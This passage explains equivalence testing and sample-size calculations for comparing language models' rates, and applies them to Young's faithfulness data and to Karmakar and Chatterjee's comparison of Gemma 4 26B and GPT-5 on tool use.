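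To claim that a small model's rate also holds for a larger model, researchers need an equivalence test, with the margin set in advance. They test two hypotheses separately: that the larger model's rate is lower by at least the margin, and that it is higher by at least the margin. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they count the rates as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

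If the true rates are equal, the number of counted cases per model for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The estimate can be too high or too low, so the 1.28 allows a 10% chance of failure on each side. With rates near 70% and a margin of 5 points, n is (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,440.

| Margin, in points | True difference, in points | Counted cases per model |
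|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | about 360 |
| 5 | 0 | about 1,440 |
| 5 | 2 | about 2,900 |
| 3 | 0 | about 4,000 |

Getting 1,440 counted cases per model takes 5,760 hinted prompts if the influence rate is 25%. None of the 12 models in Young's study had that many cases. Showing that an effect is the same size in both models takes more cases, about 2,880 for each of two conditions in each model, because the comparison combines the errors in four estimated rates.

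Two models in Young's data nearly pass an equivalence test. OLMo-3-7B and QwQ-32B had rates of 56.9% and 56.3%, and the 90% interval for the difference is −3.7 to 4.9 points, just inside a 5-point margin. But Young did not set a margin in advance, and the clustering correction used earlier widens the interval to −4.5 to 5.7, beyond that margin. The match also depends on the classifier, since Young's pipeline puts the 7B model almost 14 points ahead.

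Karmakar and Chatterjee ran a planned equivalence test comparing Gemma 4 26B with GPT-5, using a margin of 10 points set in advance. The test measured success at using tools, not faithfulness. It covered 30 tasks, each with three wordings and three runs, for 270 pairs. Gemma succeeded in 60.0% of runs and GPT-5 in 59.6%. The 90% interval for the difference was −4.0 to 5.1 points, which is within the margin, so the two models met the test's criterion for equivalence.

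The interval may be too narrow for a claim about tool use in general, because the 270 pairs come from only 30 tasks. In one group of tasks, all nine of GPT-5's failures were on the same task, which suggests strong clustering. If the differences within a task have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens to about −8 to 9 points and the models still pass, but they fail if the correlation is above about 0.43.

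The average also combines differences that cancel out. Gemma was 20 points better at following instructions without tools and 10 points worse at long plans. Each of the six difficulty levels had only 45 to 49 pairs, and the models passed the equivalence test only at the level with a single tool call. At three of the other levels, the 95% intervals were more than 30 points wide, too wide to show whether the models were equivalent.

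The two models also failed for different reasons on the long plans. GPT-5 mostly gave up early or made a plan without carrying it out, and these failures made up 63% of its runs. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its runs and called tools that did not exist in another 36%. Doubling the number of steps helped GPT-5 on one task, but Karmakar and Chatterjee expect that it would only give Gemma more chances to call nonexistent tools. A researcher who saw only that the models' success rates matched could therefore choose the wrong way to improve the larger model.
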